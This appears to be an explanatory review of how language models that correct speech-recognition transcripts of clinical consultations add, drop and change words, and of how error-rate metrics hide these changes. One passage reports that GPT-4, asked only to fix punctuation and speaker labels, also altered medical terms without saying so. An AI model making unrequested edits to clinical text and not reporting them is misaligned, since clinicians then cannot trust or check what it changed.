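# Words Added and Dropped When Language Models Correct Clinical Transcripts

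## What happens when a language model corrects a clinical transcript?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. In medicine, it is mainly used to transcribe notes that clinicians dictate, or whole consultations from which software then drafts a note. ASR makes mistakes, particularly with drug names and other technical words, so developers often pass its output to a large language model, called a corrector, with an instruction to fix them. The corrector usually works without the audio. Correctors fix many errors, but they also add words that nobody said and leave out some that were spoken. The added or missing words can describe a patient's drugs, drinking habits or pulse rate.

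### From recording to signed record

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes the usual process in five steps. A microphone records the consultation. A speech recogniser converts the recording into a transcript with speaker labels. A language model drafts a clinical note from the transcript, sometimes with material from the patient's existing record. The clinician reads and approves the draft. The approved text then enters the electronic health record.

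If a developer uses a corrector, it runs between the recogniser and the drafting model. The recogniser produces the raw transcript, and the corrector edits it to produce the corrected transcript, which the drafting model works from. From that point on, a word the corrector added looks exactly like a word the patient spoke, and a word it dropped is no longer available.

The recordings and transcripts needed to check a note may also be deleted. Products differ in how long they keep them, and the review prefers automatic deletion where appropriate. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to make sure that users review and approve outputs before any further action. It also suggests asking suppliers whether users can read and correct the transcript. A clinician who cannot open the transcript can check the draft note only against memory.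 Clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described fixing transcription mistakes at this stage, including misspelt names of less common medicines such as chemotherapy infusion drugs.

Professional transcriptionists corrected speech-recognition text before language models did. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 dictated notes that a transcriptionist edited before the physician signed them. The raw text had 7.4 errors per 100 words, the edited text 0.4 and the signed notes 0.3. The edited text came back a median of about an hour after the dictation ended. A language model is much faster. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite a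 pilot of 20 recordings in which correction took a median of 3.9 seconds.

The correction can also be accurate. In that evaluation, one speaker read 100 published surgical case reports aloud, and the team ran the recordings through eight systems. When the language model GPT-5 corrected the output of the recogniser GPT-4o Transcribe, the median word error rate (explained below) fell from 9.27% to 4.05%. One correction changed "flucocytosine", which is not a drug, to flucloxacillin, an antibiotic that fitted the staphylococcal infection in the report.

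How much a corrector helps depends on the recogniser. In *The Sound of Healthcare*, Adedeji, Joshi and Doohan (2024) tested several pairings of recogniser and language model on 57 mock consultations. Google's Gemini Ultra cut the number of medical-term errors in transcripts from one recogniser, Chirp, from 985 to 499. With Whisper, a stronger recogniser, the best pairing removed only 11 of 323 such errors.

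Recognisers have improved since. OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide still describes cleaning up a transcript with a text model, and advises developers to check the corrections against the original audio. But it now recommends starting with a newer recogniser, gpt-transcribe, which accepts background context and a list of expected terms directly. Whisper and GPT-4o Transcribe will shut down on OpenAI's service in February 2027. According to The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*, the new model has a word error rate of 3.31% on a general benchmark, but that figure can't be used to predict its accuracy in a clinic. When a raw transcript contains fewer errors, a correcting model has fewer to fix and more correct words that it could change by mistake.

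### Correcting and summarising

A corrector should return every word the speakers said and no others, and developers put this in the instructions. Adedeji and colleagues told their models to mirror the spoken content "without adding new material". In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) gave one corrector the rule "Do NOT delete or add words".

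Summarising a consultation has a different standard from correcting its transcript. The person or model writing a clinical note has to judge what is relevant and what can safely be left out, as O’Kane and colleagues point out in their review. Omitting the patient's remarks about parking improves a note, but in a corrected transcript the same omission is an error, if a harmless one.

The review reports that when language models drafted notes, 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and omissions affected 3.45% of transcript sentences. These figures don't measure what a model adds or drops when it corrects a transcript, so correction needs separate evidence.

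NHS England makes a similar regulatory distinction. A product that only produces transcripts, which qualified users can easily verify, is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI for further processing, such as summarising, probably is. Correctors are hard to classify because their output looks like a transcript but comes from generative AI.

### Kinds of error

Researchers count errors by comparing a transcript with a reference transcript, a human-checked record of what the speakers said. A transcript can differ from the reference in three ways, and the raw text that Zhou and colleagues examined contains all three.

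- A **substitution** puts a different word in place of a spoken one. A physician dictated Rapamune, which protects transplanted organs from rejection, and the transcript had verapamil, a heart drug.
- An **insertion** is a word that nobody said. The word "no" appeared in front of "distal biliary obstruction" and reversed the finding.
- An **omission** is a spoken word missing from the transcript; error-rate formulas call it a deletion. A list of four allergies shrank to one, yellow dye.

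Speech recognisers made all of these errors before any language model was involved. Of the 8,161 errors in the raw text, 27.0% were insertions and 34.7% were omissions. In one case, a physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN" (as needed). The recogniser dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, so the optional dose became a regular one in the signed note.

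When a language model corrects a transcript, the origin of an error matters as well as its form. An introduced error is one the model makes where the raw transcript was right. A propagated error is a speech recogniser's mistake that the model leaves in place. Kudryavtsev and colleagues give examples of both from medical dictation that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected without the audio. The model introduced an error when it changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", and propagated one when it left "see you soon" where the speaker had said "seizure".

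Some cases fit neither definition. A speaker in the same recordings said "oxiconazole", an antifungal. The recogniser produced "oxyconosol", and the corrector changed that to "oxycontin", a brand of opioid. The corrector did not change a correct word, because the raw transcript was already wrong, but it did not leave the original error unchanged either. Kudryavtsev and colleagues acknowledge that their counting method does not register such swaps.

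Any error is clinically significant if it could lead a reader to misunderstand the patient's condition or care. In their surgical study, O'Kane and colleagues classified such errors as resolved, remaining or newly introduced after correction. One error that remained was a "6%" that should have been "60%".

### Word error rate and alignment

The standard score, word error rate (WER), adds up the three kinds of error and divides by the length of the reference transcript:

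WER = (substitutions + omissions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the reference transcript

To count the differences between a transcript and a reference text, software first aligns their words, inserting gaps where they help matching words line up. A word opposite a different word is a substitution. A transcript word opposite a gap is an insertion, and a reference word opposite a gap is an omission. Many alignments are possible, and the software looks for the one that needs the fewest changes.

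The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives the example of a 13-word fragment of a telephone call whose transcript has six substitutions, three insertions and one omission. The transcript's word error rate (WER) is 10/13, or 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

sclite, a widely used scoring program from NIST, the US standards institute, picks the alignment with the lowest total penalty. A matching word adds no penalty, an insertion or omission adds 3, and a substitution adds 4. These penalties affect any attempt to count added and dropped words separately. Suppose a corrector drops "daily" from a prescription and adds "intravenous" at the same spot. An omission plus an insertion would add 6, so the program reports one substitution instead, although the prescription has lost its dosing frequency and gained a route of administration.

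Scorers also tidy both texts first so that differences in style do not count as errors. They remove punctuation and capitals, and often fillers such as "um", but their rules vary. Adedeji and colleagues wrote numerals out as words and split hyphenated terms. Kudryavtsev and colleagues did not merge split compounds, so 77 of the 182 words counted as inserted in Gemini's own first transcripts of the medical dictation were halves of terms such as "post operative" or "10 mg" that the reference wrote as one word.

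### One sentence, three corrections

An invented example shows how the score behaves. The reference transcript has 13 words, counting "112" as one:

> morphine ten milligrams daily, half a bottle of wine most nights, pulse 112

The recogniser outputs "more fine" for "morphine" and gets everything else right. Alignment pairs "morphine" with one of the two wrong words and treats the other as an insertion. Which of them it pairs makes no difference to the total: one substitution and one insertion, so WER is 2/13. ("Post operative" for "postoperative" would score exactly the same.)

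Now take three possible corrected transcripts. All of them repair "morphine", and each contains a new mistake.

| Version | Text | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | more fine ten milligrams daily, half a bottle of wine most nights, pulse 112 | 1 substitution, 1 insertion | 2/13 (15.4%) |
| Changed pulse | morphine ten milligrams daily, half a bottle of wine most nights, pulse **121** | 1 substitution | 1/13 (7.7%) |
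| Added route | **intravenous** morphine ten milligrams daily, half a bottle of wine most nights, pulse 112 | 1 insertion | 1/13 (7.7%) |
| Dropped wine | morphine ten milligrams daily, half a bottle most nights, pulse 112 | 2 omissions | 2/13 (15.4%) |

Staff use vital signs such as the pulse to judge how ill a patient is and how closely to watch them. *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) calls for at least hourly monitoring and an urgent assessment when the total score from the vital signs is five or more. *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) puts every pulse from 111 to 130 in one band, so this slip would not change the score. It could still mislead a doctor who compares the reading with an earlier one.

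The route matters because ten milligrams of morphine injected into a vein has a much stronger effect than ten milligrams taken by mouth. The example doesn't show that correctors often add routes, or that they add more medical terms than they remove. When Gemini Ultra corrected Chirp's output in a study by Adedeji and colleagues, the average number of wrongly inserted medical terms fell slightly, from 2.89 per transcript to 2.67.

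The wine matters because alcohol and morphine together can dangerously slow a patient's breathing, and a regular drinker who stops suddenly in hospital may go into withdrawal. Without "of wine", the reader cannot tell whether the bottle held alcohol, or how much. Half a bottle of wine contains about five UK units, while half a bottle of whisky contains about fourteen.

WER falls by half in two of the versions and stays the same in the third. If the three versions came from three patients with the same raw transcript, the pooled rate would drop from 6/39 to 4/39, or from 15.4% to 10.3%. Correction helped somewhat, since the raw transcript did not name the drug at all, but every patient's record would contain a clinical error that the recogniser did not make.

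The size of the improvement also depends on the tidying rules. If the scorer spells out numbers, changing "one hundred and twelve" to "one hundred and twenty one" counts as a substitution and an insertion. The version with the changed pulse then scores 2/16, the same as the raw transcript.

The medical concept word error rate (MC-WER) counts only errors in medical terms, but like the ordinary word error rate, it gives harmless and dangerous substitutions the same weight, as *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) notes. Neither rate can distinguish introduced errors from propagated ones, because that requires comparing three texts (the reference, the raw transcript and the corrected transcript) and each rate compares only two.

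## Which clinical terms did correction add or drop in the first study to count them?

*The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, published in January 2025 by researchers at Google Cloud and Intron Health, was the first study to count how a corrector changes the errors in each category of medical term. It found that correction removed far more errors than it added. But the corrected transcripts had more wrongly inserted drug names, substance-use terms and measurements than the originals, and they were missing more substance-use terms and measurement values.

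### 191 simulated consultations

The recordings came from three collections, all of acted consultations because privacy rules make recordings of real ones hard to obtain.

| Set | Consultations | Audio | Who played the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian | 25 | about 4 hours | Nigerian medical professionals, as both doctor and patient |
| UK | 57 | about 9 hours | 7 clinicians and 57 actors |
| US | 109 | about 22 hours | senior medical students and resident doctors, in both roles |

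Intron Health supplied the Nigerian recordings, which have eleven speakers. The UK set is described in *PriMock57* (2022). Each actor received a case card with the patient's symptoms, background and social history. The third set is only loosely American. A Canadian team made the recordings but used American spelling in the transcripts, as Fareez, Parikh and colleagues explain in *A dataset of simulated patient-physician medical interviews* (2022).

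The way that team produced its reference transcripts could also affect the scores. Microsoft software wrote a first draft, and people corrected it while listening to the audio. In one published sample, they changed the software's "I I have had this cough" to "I have had this cough". If the speaker did repeat the word, a recogniser that correctly wrote it twice would be marked as making an insertion error, and a corrector that removed the repetition would get credit for fixing it.

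### Recognisers, correctors and prompts

Six speech recognisers transcribed the recordings: Amazon Transcribe Medical, Microsoft's Azure Speech-to-Text, Soniox, OpenAI's Whisper Large V3, NVIDIA's Canary-1B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts audio as well as text. Three language models then worked on the transcripts without the audio: Gemini 1.5 Pro again, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

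The work had three stages, each with its own prompt and a set of worked examples. The model first repaired the punctuation, then labelled each sentence "Doctor" or "Patient" with a short justification, and finally corrected the words. The researchers gave it ten lines at a time for the labelling and the correction.

The published correction prompt has instructions to look for likely mistakes in context, pay special attention to drug names and procedures, allow for accents and consider words that sound alike. The model should also preserve the original meaning and "Verify that corrected terms align with the medical context". The prompt has no rule against adding or dropping words, and a drug can fit the medical context even if no one mentioned it.

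An explicit rule against adding material might not have helped much. The Google researchers had developed their method a year earlier on the UK recordings, when Adedeji and colleagues also tried a single prompt with no worked examples. It asked the model to correct the text and label the speakers in one step, without adding new material. Errors in medical terms rose in every pairing of transcription system and language model they reported. With GPT-4 correcting Whisper's transcripts, they rose from 322 to 927. The lack of examples and the combined task may explain much of the increase, but the ban on new material didn't prevent it.

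The same experiments showed that a model may change medical terms without being asked. GPT-4 did best in the staged version when its instructions covered only punctuation and speaker labels, but it also fixed some terms without saying so. When it was told to correct errors, it began changing words that were already right. The 2025 counts compare the recogniser's raw output with the text after the correction stage, so a term could have been added or dropped at any of the three stages.

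### Changes by category

The researchers sorted the errors with Google's Healthcare Natural Language API, a service that finds medical terms in a text and assigns each one to a category. They published category counts only for Canary-1B's transcripts of the 25 Nigerian consultations and Gemini 1.5 Pro's corrections of them. Each figure in the table is the number of errors after correction minus the number before, so a minus sign means improvement. A dash marks a change that the paper's text does not mention individually.

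| Category | Substitutions | Insertions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical problems | −63 | −42 | −21 |
| Medications | −44 | **+12** | – |
| Medication routes | – | −54 | – |
| Laboratory data | −26 | – | −10 |
| Procedures | – | – | −15 |
| Body functions | – | – | −10 |
| Substance-use terms | – | **+10** | **+6** |
| Measurement results | – | **+6** | – |
| Measurement values | – | – | **+4** |

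Correction reduced the number of wrongly inserted medication routes more than any other type of insertion. Google Cloud defines a route as the location in the body where someone administers a drug.

The size of the fall also depends on the recogniser. A count can't go below zero, so Canary's raw transcripts must have contained at least 54 wrongly inserted routes, or more than two per consultation. A recogniser that rarely inserted routes would have left the corrector little to remove.

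The corrected transcripts had 44 fewer medication substitutions but 12 more medication insertions. A team that checked only for wrong drug names would have concluded that correction made the medication record safer, and would have missed the extra drugs.

Substance use is the only category with a reported rise in both insertions and omissions. The paper gives no examples of the terms, so the ten additional insertions might include a drinking problem that the patient never mentioned, or just a repeated "alcohol" in a sentence that already had the word. Both errors would count equally, though their consequences for the patient would be very different.

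Google Cloud has two easily confused categories for body measurements, "result" and "value". For laboratory tests, it defines a result as a description such as "increased" or "negative". If the same distinction applies to body measurements, the six extra insertions were words like "high", and the four extra omissions were numbers. The paper, however, describes the result category more broadly, as basic vital signs and measurements.

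### What the net changes can hide

The table shows net changes, so a corrector with a change of +10 in substance-use terms could have added ten and removed none, or added 50 and removed 40. A corrector that did the second would be far less reliable, but it would have the same entry. The improvements are also net changes, so Gemini may have added some medication routes of its own while removing a larger number of Canary's.

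Some of the extra drug names may have replaced ordinary words that the recogniser had already garbled, so the rises do not count only errors that correction introduced.

The reported decreases in errors total 285 and the reported increases total 38, a ratio of 7.5 to one. These totals exclude the changes marked with a dash and give every error equal weight. The researchers did not ask clinicians to rate how much harm the errors might cause.

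The rises are also small. The 16 additional substance-use errors average about two for every three consultations, and the published counts don't show how they were spread. A single long conversation about drinking could account for most of them. The paper reports no significance tests for the categories and no starting totals, so readers can't tell whether ten more insertions doubled the number or barely changed it. With 25 consultations and eleven speakers, the +6 and +4 for measurements could easily be due to chance.

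The earlier UK study offers some support for the narrower conclusion that correction removes wrong words more readily than added ones. When Gemini Ultra corrected transcripts from the recogniser Chirp, Adedeji and colleagues found that the average number of substituted medical terms per transcript fell from 6.71 to 2.31, a drop of about two thirds. Omissions halved, from 7.61 to 3.77, but insertions fell by only 8%. Across all the systems they tested, the researchers found insertions and omissions harder to correct than substitutions.

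The study's scoring may have made the insertions look rarer than they were. Language models sometimes keep generating text after they should have stopped, so the researchers compared each output with the text the model had received. If more than 20 words at the end had no match, they cut those words before counting errors. A clinic using the same model without this filter would have kept the extra text.

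These results do not confirm the pattern for substance-use terms or measurements. The 2024 paper breaks errors down by category for the raw transcripts but does not report how correction changed each category. It also used a different recogniser and corrector. Its results suggest only that the persistence of insertions after correction was not peculiar to Canary and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Weak and strong recognisers

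Across all words, correction helped most when the raw transcript was poor. The next table shows the word error rate (WER) before and after Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected the transcripts.

| Recogniser | Nigerian set | UK set | US set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.3% → 8.5% |
| Canary-1B | 24.2% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.1% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% |
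| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 14.2% → 18.2% | 10.0% → 12.1% | 6.3% → 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

Every raw rate above 14.2% improved, and every rate of 10.2% or less got worse. In between, Soniox's transcripts of the UK recordings improved slightly, while Amazon's transcripts of the Nigerian ones got much worse. These cut-offs come from one corrector and one prompt, and another model would probably have different ones. Still, they show that a developer can't assume a correction step that improved one recogniser's output will improve another's.

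Gemini's corrections made its own transcripts worse in all three sets. On the US recordings, the standard deviation between consultations also rose from 2.3 percentage points to 9.1. That suggests a few transcripts got much worse while many others changed much less, so a small rise in the average can hide a serious failure in one patient's record.

Correction reduced errors in medical terms less than in other words. Gemini 1.5 Pro's correction of Canary's Nigerian transcripts, the source of the category counts, reduced the medical concept word error rate (MC-WER) from 30.2% to 25.8%. Among the other recognisers' transcripts that Gemini corrected, the largest gain in the paper's results was less than one percentage point. On the UK recordings, Gemini's correction of Canary's transcripts cut the ordinary word error rate by about a quarter but left the medical rate unchanged at 13.3%.

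Azure's US transcripts show more clearly how WER alone can mislead. Correction lowered their WER from 14.3% to 8.5%, the biggest relative improvement in the table, but raised their MC-WER from 4.2% to 5.1%. Part of the drop in WER may have come from removing repetitions that the reference transcripts also left out.

The pairing of Canary and Gemini, which the researchers call representative, was unusually favourable for medical terms, at least on the Nigerian recordings. The category counts therefore come from a case in which correction had plenty of errors to fix and fixed many of them. The other pairings with Gemini had a worse balance of medical terms repaired to terms damaged, but the researchers don't report which categories were affected.

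### Misspellings and plausible mistakes

Many of the corrections were to spelling. Depending on the set, 68% to 79% of the wrong medical terms in Canary's transcripts differed from the right ones by fewer than five characters. Gemini fixed about two thirds of these in each set. A typical example in *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* is "fexifenadine", which Gemini changed to fexofenadine, an antihistamine.

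Correctors had more trouble when the wrong word also made sense, as in confusions between "relieved" and "really eased", or between metformin, a diabetes drug, and warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Errors between similarly spelled words can also be hard to correct. Amoxicillin and ampicillin are close enough to count as a near miss, but they are different antibiotics, and a model without the audio may be unable to tell which one the doctor named.

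Adedeji and colleagues had noticed the same thing in 2024. Chirp often produced nonsense that language models could detect as errors, such as "exthema" for "eczema". Whisper's mistakes were more often real words that suited the conversation, such as "antibodies" for "antibiotics". This helps explain why correction improved Chirp's transcripts so much more than Whisper's.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. According to Google Cloud's *model versions* page, the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that made the corrections was released on May 24, 2024 and retired exactly a year later, so nobody can rerun it through Google's service to see whether the same categories get worse. O'Kane and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5, still left at least one clinically significant error in 30% of the surgical transcripts it corrected.

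### Nobody had to find the errors

In the 2025 study, software did all the scoring by comparing each transcript with its reference. The researchers did not ask clinicians, transcriptionists or a second language model to find mistakes in the corrected text. Their counts are evidence that additions and omissions occur, but they don't show whether a reader would overlook an added drug name more often than a wrong one.

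Adedeji and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper that correction could hide systematic errors in a transcript. They recommended showing reviewers how confident the system was and linking the text to the original recording, but they tested neither. The difference they observed between Chirp and Whisper was in what language models could repair. Human readers may also find "exthema" easier to notice than "antibodies", but both are substitutions, so this would not show that insertions and omissions are harder to detect.

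## How are the corrector's own errors counted, and what do the usual scores hide?

The category counts from the Nigerian consultations depend on software that identifies medical terms and then pairs the terms in one text with those in the other. Either step can cause the software to count false errors or miss real ones. Even if both steps worked perfectly, the scores would still mix the corrector's mistakes with the recogniser's.

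### How the medical score works

The medical concept word error rate (MC-WER) has the same form as the ordinary rate:

MC-WER = (substituted terms + omitted terms + inserted terms) ÷ number of medical terms in the reference transcript

To compute it, Adedeji and colleagues tidy both texts, run Google's extractor on each separately to mark the medical terms, then align the terms and count the differences. A term counts as one unit however many words it has.

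If a recogniser writes "high tension" for "hypertension", the ordinary word error rate (WER) counts a substitution and an insertion, but under that last rule MC-WER counts a single substitution, as *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* explains. A corrector that restores "hypertension" removes two errors from WER and one from MC-WER. So when WER improves more than MC-WER, part of the difference may come from how the recogniser split words.

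The extractor matters more. Suppose it marks six terms (morphine, ten, milligrams, daily, pulse and 112) in the invented sentence from earlier, "morphine ten milligrams daily, half a bottle of wine most nights, pulse 112". The raw transcript, with "more fine", has an MC-WER of 1/6. Correcting the drug but changing the pulse to 121 leaves the score at 1/6, and so does adding "intravenous". Correcting the drug and dropping "of wine" lowers it to zero, because the extractor did not mark the wine. Google Cloud's substance category covers descriptions of the abuse of a psychoactive substance, which may or may not include half a bottle of wine most nights.

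A correct repair can also make an old error visible. In one of the UK consultations, a recogniser wrote "fexopened" for the antihistamine fexofenadine. Suppose it had written that word twice where the doctor said the drug's name once. The extra "fexopened" is an insertion, but the extractor is unlikely to recognise it as a medicine, so MC-WER probably does not count it. If the corrector then changes both copies to "fexofenadine", the transcript gains an inserted drug name, although the number of extra words has not changed.

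According to Google Cloud's *Use the Healthcare Natural Language API*, the extractor relies on context-aware models, so repairing a drug name could also lead it to mark a neighbouring word that it hadn't marked before. If it didn't mark that word in the reference, the word would count as an inserted term even though the speaker said it.

Either effect could have contributed to the 12 extra medication insertions in the Nigerian consultations. This is an inference from how the score works, and nobody outside the project can check it because the researchers did not publish the individual errors.

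### Fixed lists and missing insertions

Extractors also change when their suppliers update them. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) replaces the extractor with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury, so that two laboratories scoring the same files get the same number. Behling scored the same transcripts with the list and with an off-the-shelf extractor. On a set of Indian medical recordings, the dictation recogniser MedASR had a medical error rate of 18.6% with the list and 28.5% with the extractor. On the UK consultations, the two methods agreed to within 1.7 percentage points for every recogniser. When one method statistically supported ranking one recogniser above another, the other method never reversed the order.

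Behling's fixed list contains no bare numbers, so a changed pulse reading would not affect the score, and the list covers only about a fifth of the medical words that human annotators marked in the Indian recordings. Behling also removes all the ordinary words before aligning what is left. A drug that the corrector drops at the start of a recording can then be matched with one that it adds much later, and the two errors count as a single substitution. Aligning the full texts first gave rates 0.8 to 1.7 points higher.

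Some medical scores do not count insertions. In *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a study of Hausa speech, the medical term error rate is the share of medical terms in the reference that are missing from the transcript. A corrector could add a drug to every sentence without worsening this score. The researchers advise against using it on its own.

### Repair, damage and insertions

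Kudryavtsev and colleagues separate the corrector's errors from the recogniser's by aligning the reference with the raw transcript and again with the corrected one. Each reference word is then either right or wrong in each transcript, where "wrong" means substituted or omitted.

A repaired word was wrong and became right. A damaged word was right and became wrong. Words that were wrong in both transcripts cancel out, so the number of wrong words falls by the number repaired minus the number damaged. Inserted words have no counterpart in the reference and need a term of their own. Dividing everything by the length of the reference gives:

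fall in WER = (repaired words − damaged words + insertions removed) ÷ number of words in the reference transcript

"Insertions removed" means the number of inserted words in the raw transcript minus the number in the corrected one. It is negative if the corrector adds more insertions than it removes.

In the morphine example, the reference has 13 words, and the raw transcript has one substitution and one insertion. The three corrected versions come out like this:

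| Version | Repaired | Damaged | Insertions removed | Fall in WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed pulse | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1/13 |
| Added route | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/13 |
| Dropped wine | 1 | 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |

The version that adds "intravenous" scores better here than it should. Its damage is zero because only a spoken word can be damaged. Its insertion figure is also zero because the corrector removed one extra word, the stray half of "more fine", and added another, "intravenous". Repair and damage are gross counts, but the insertion figure is net, so it can hide an invented word.

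Damage has a different problem, which is that it counts substitutions and omissions together. An evaluator can separate them by checking what is aligned with each damaged word in the corrected transcript. Another word there means a substitution, and a gap means an omission. The changed pulse is then one damaging substitution, and the lost wine is two damaging omissions. Kudryavtsev and colleagues do not report this split, so their damage figures can't show how often a corrector dropped words.

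The equation also doesn't count changes from one wrong word to another. These include the swap of a misspelt antifungal for OxyContin, but also some useful changes. When a doctor asked whether a patient had "gone to the toilet more often", one recogniser transcribed it as "gained to 200 more often", and a language model changed this to "gone to the bathroom more often". Replacing "200" with "bathroom" restored the meaning, but the reference has "toilet", so both words count as errors.

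The choice of alignment made little difference. Several alignments can be equally short, and each may give slightly different components. Kudryavtsev and colleagues tried two rules for choosing between them, and no reported rate changed by more than 0.02 percentage points.

### Splitting the insertions

Inserted words need the same treatment as damaged ones, with separate counts of those the corrector removed, left alone and added. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, published such counts for GPT-5.1 correcting West Frisian, a language of the northern Netherlands. The model received five candidate transcripts of each sentence but no audio. On 811 recordings of previously unpublished or offline text, WER fell from 21.1% to 13.8%, with these changes:

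| Error | Fixed | Left in place | Newly introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 865 | 1,185 | 119 |
| Omissions | 124 | 228 | 14 |
| Insertions | 140 | 85 | 89 |

Insertions fell from 225 to 174, but more than half of the 174 were new, which a net count would not show. The model introduced far fewer omissions than insertions. The balance was similar in a larger public set, with 115 new insertions and 26 new omissions. These are sentences read aloud in Frisian, so the proportions may not hold for English consultations, but a clinical study could publish the same kind of table.

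Separate totals for each kind of error are much more informative than WER, even without tracking individual words. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) used the language model DeepSeek v2 to correct Chinese speech transcripts and scored the results by character. Its full method lowered the total error rate from 5.06% to 4.69%, but omissions rose from 0.29% to 0.49% and insertions from 0.12% to 0.20%. The total still fell because substitutions dropped by more than those two increases combined. A plain correction prompt did far worse, raising insertions to 38.76%.

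*RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) gives medical-term error totals from before and after correction. GPT-4o chose among five Whisper transcripts of each recording and could change words only to entries on a list of medical terms. Across the Indian recordings, substitutions in those terms fell from 4,702 to 3,383, omissions from 903 to 739 and insertions from 1,012 to 946. Substitutions therefore fell by 28%, but insertions by less than 7%. Such percentages can't be calculated for the Nigerian category counts, which lack starting totals. The *RECOVER* totals are net, so they don't show how many of the 946 insertions GPT-4o introduced.

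Counting whole sentences instead of words loses more detail. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) labels a correction "help" if it makes a transcript more accurate and "harm" if it makes it less accurate. This rule correctly assigns "harm" when the model's only change to a sentence is replacing a correct "teased" with "asked". But it would label the morphine transcript "help", despite the invented "intravenous".

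### Correcting with and without the audio

Kudryavtsev and colleagues used their equation to find out what changes when a corrector can hear the recording. They had three sets of recordings:

- 3,000 Russian sentences on scientific subjects, in a synthetic voice
- 300 excerpts from Russian audiobooks
- 300 English medical recordings from the Indian collection that Behling also used

EkaCare's *Advancing Healthcare AI Evaluation in India* describes the medical collection as a mix of isolated terms, narrated sentences and impromptu conversations, with many Indian brand names. The researchers dropped recordings for which at least one system returned nothing, which left 2,260, 270 and 284.

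The main corrector was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts audio. It corrected its own transcripts of the recordings and those from a separate recogniser, Whisper for English and GigaAM for Russian. It corrected each transcript once with the recording and once without it. As a control, it also transcribed the recordings a second time without seeing any text.

The researchers reported WER and the three components, along with the break-rate, which is the share of error-free inputs that come back with at least one error. The medical results were:

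| Text that Gemini corrected | Audio | Fall in WER, points | Break-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own draft (WER 17.65%) | No | 0.88 | 12.8% |
| Its own draft (WER 17.65%) | Yes | 0.79 | 2.3% |
| Whisper's transcript (WER 16.06%) | No | −0.05 | 13.8% |
| Whisper's transcript (WER 16.06%) | Yes | 1.52 | 6.9% |

For Gemini's own drafts, WER barely differs between correcting with the audio and correcting without it. Yet without the audio, the model spoiled about one in eight of the drafts that had been perfect, and with it about one in 43. On the Russian sets, adding the audio also lowered this break-rate for Gemini's own drafts, from 31.9% to 2.6% on the synthetic speech and from 16.3% to 1.0% on the audiobooks.

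The medical WER hardly moved when Gemini had the audio, because the improvements and losses almost exactly cancelled. Measured as a share of the words in the reference, Gemini damaged fewer words, by 1.72 percentage points, but it also repaired fewer, by 0.74 points, and left more insertions in place, by 1.08 points.

Most of the extra insertions with audio are spelling differences. When Gemini corrected without audio, it joined many of the split compounds in its drafts, such as "10 mg" for "10mg", and 40 stray halves remained as insertions. With audio, 80 remained. The published percentages imply that the transcripts made with audio had about 44 more inserted words in total, so split compounds account for nearly all of the difference. Each join also improves the score twice, because it counts as both a repaired word and a removed insertion.

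Gemini also transcribed more of the hesitations in the recordings. Its drafts contained "uh" six times before correction with audio and 14 times after. The researchers acknowledge that a scorer which ignored fillers and split compounds could reverse the WER result and put correction with audio ahead.

Some of the extra repairs made without audio were more than cosmetic. Gemini's draft had "forxa" for Forxiga, a diabetes drug, and the model corrected it from its general knowledge of drugs when it had no recording, but left it alone when it did. On Whisper's transcripts, though, the model repaired more with the audio (3.31% of the reference words) than without it (2.06%). The researchers suggest that the recording adds little when the model has already used it to write the draft, but offers new evidence about another system's text.

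### Limits of the audio comparison

Gemini also received different prompts with and without the recording. Without it, Gemini was instructed to edit cautiously and leave doubtful passages unchanged, while with it, Gemini was instructed to transcribe what it heard, using the text as a hint. The prompts probably don't explain the difference in damage, since the model did more damage under the stricter instructions. They may well explain part of the difference in repairs to Whisper's transcripts, because without audio the model was instructed to keep unfamiliar words that sounded plausible. Prompt wording alone can have a large effect, since the control transcripts differed from the drafts only in their prompt and had a medical WER 2.53 points lower.

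That control raises another doubt, because Gemini may simply transcribe the recording again when it has both the recording and its own draft, making little use of the draft. It would then reproduce most of the draft's correct words, so the break-rate would be low without any careful checking.

The break-rates for the medical and audiobook recordings are also based on few error-free inputs, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for them. Harmless spelling changes count as breaks. The rate covers only inputs that start out perfect, so it would exclude a transcript like the one with "more fine", whatever the corrector did to the words about the wine or the pulse.

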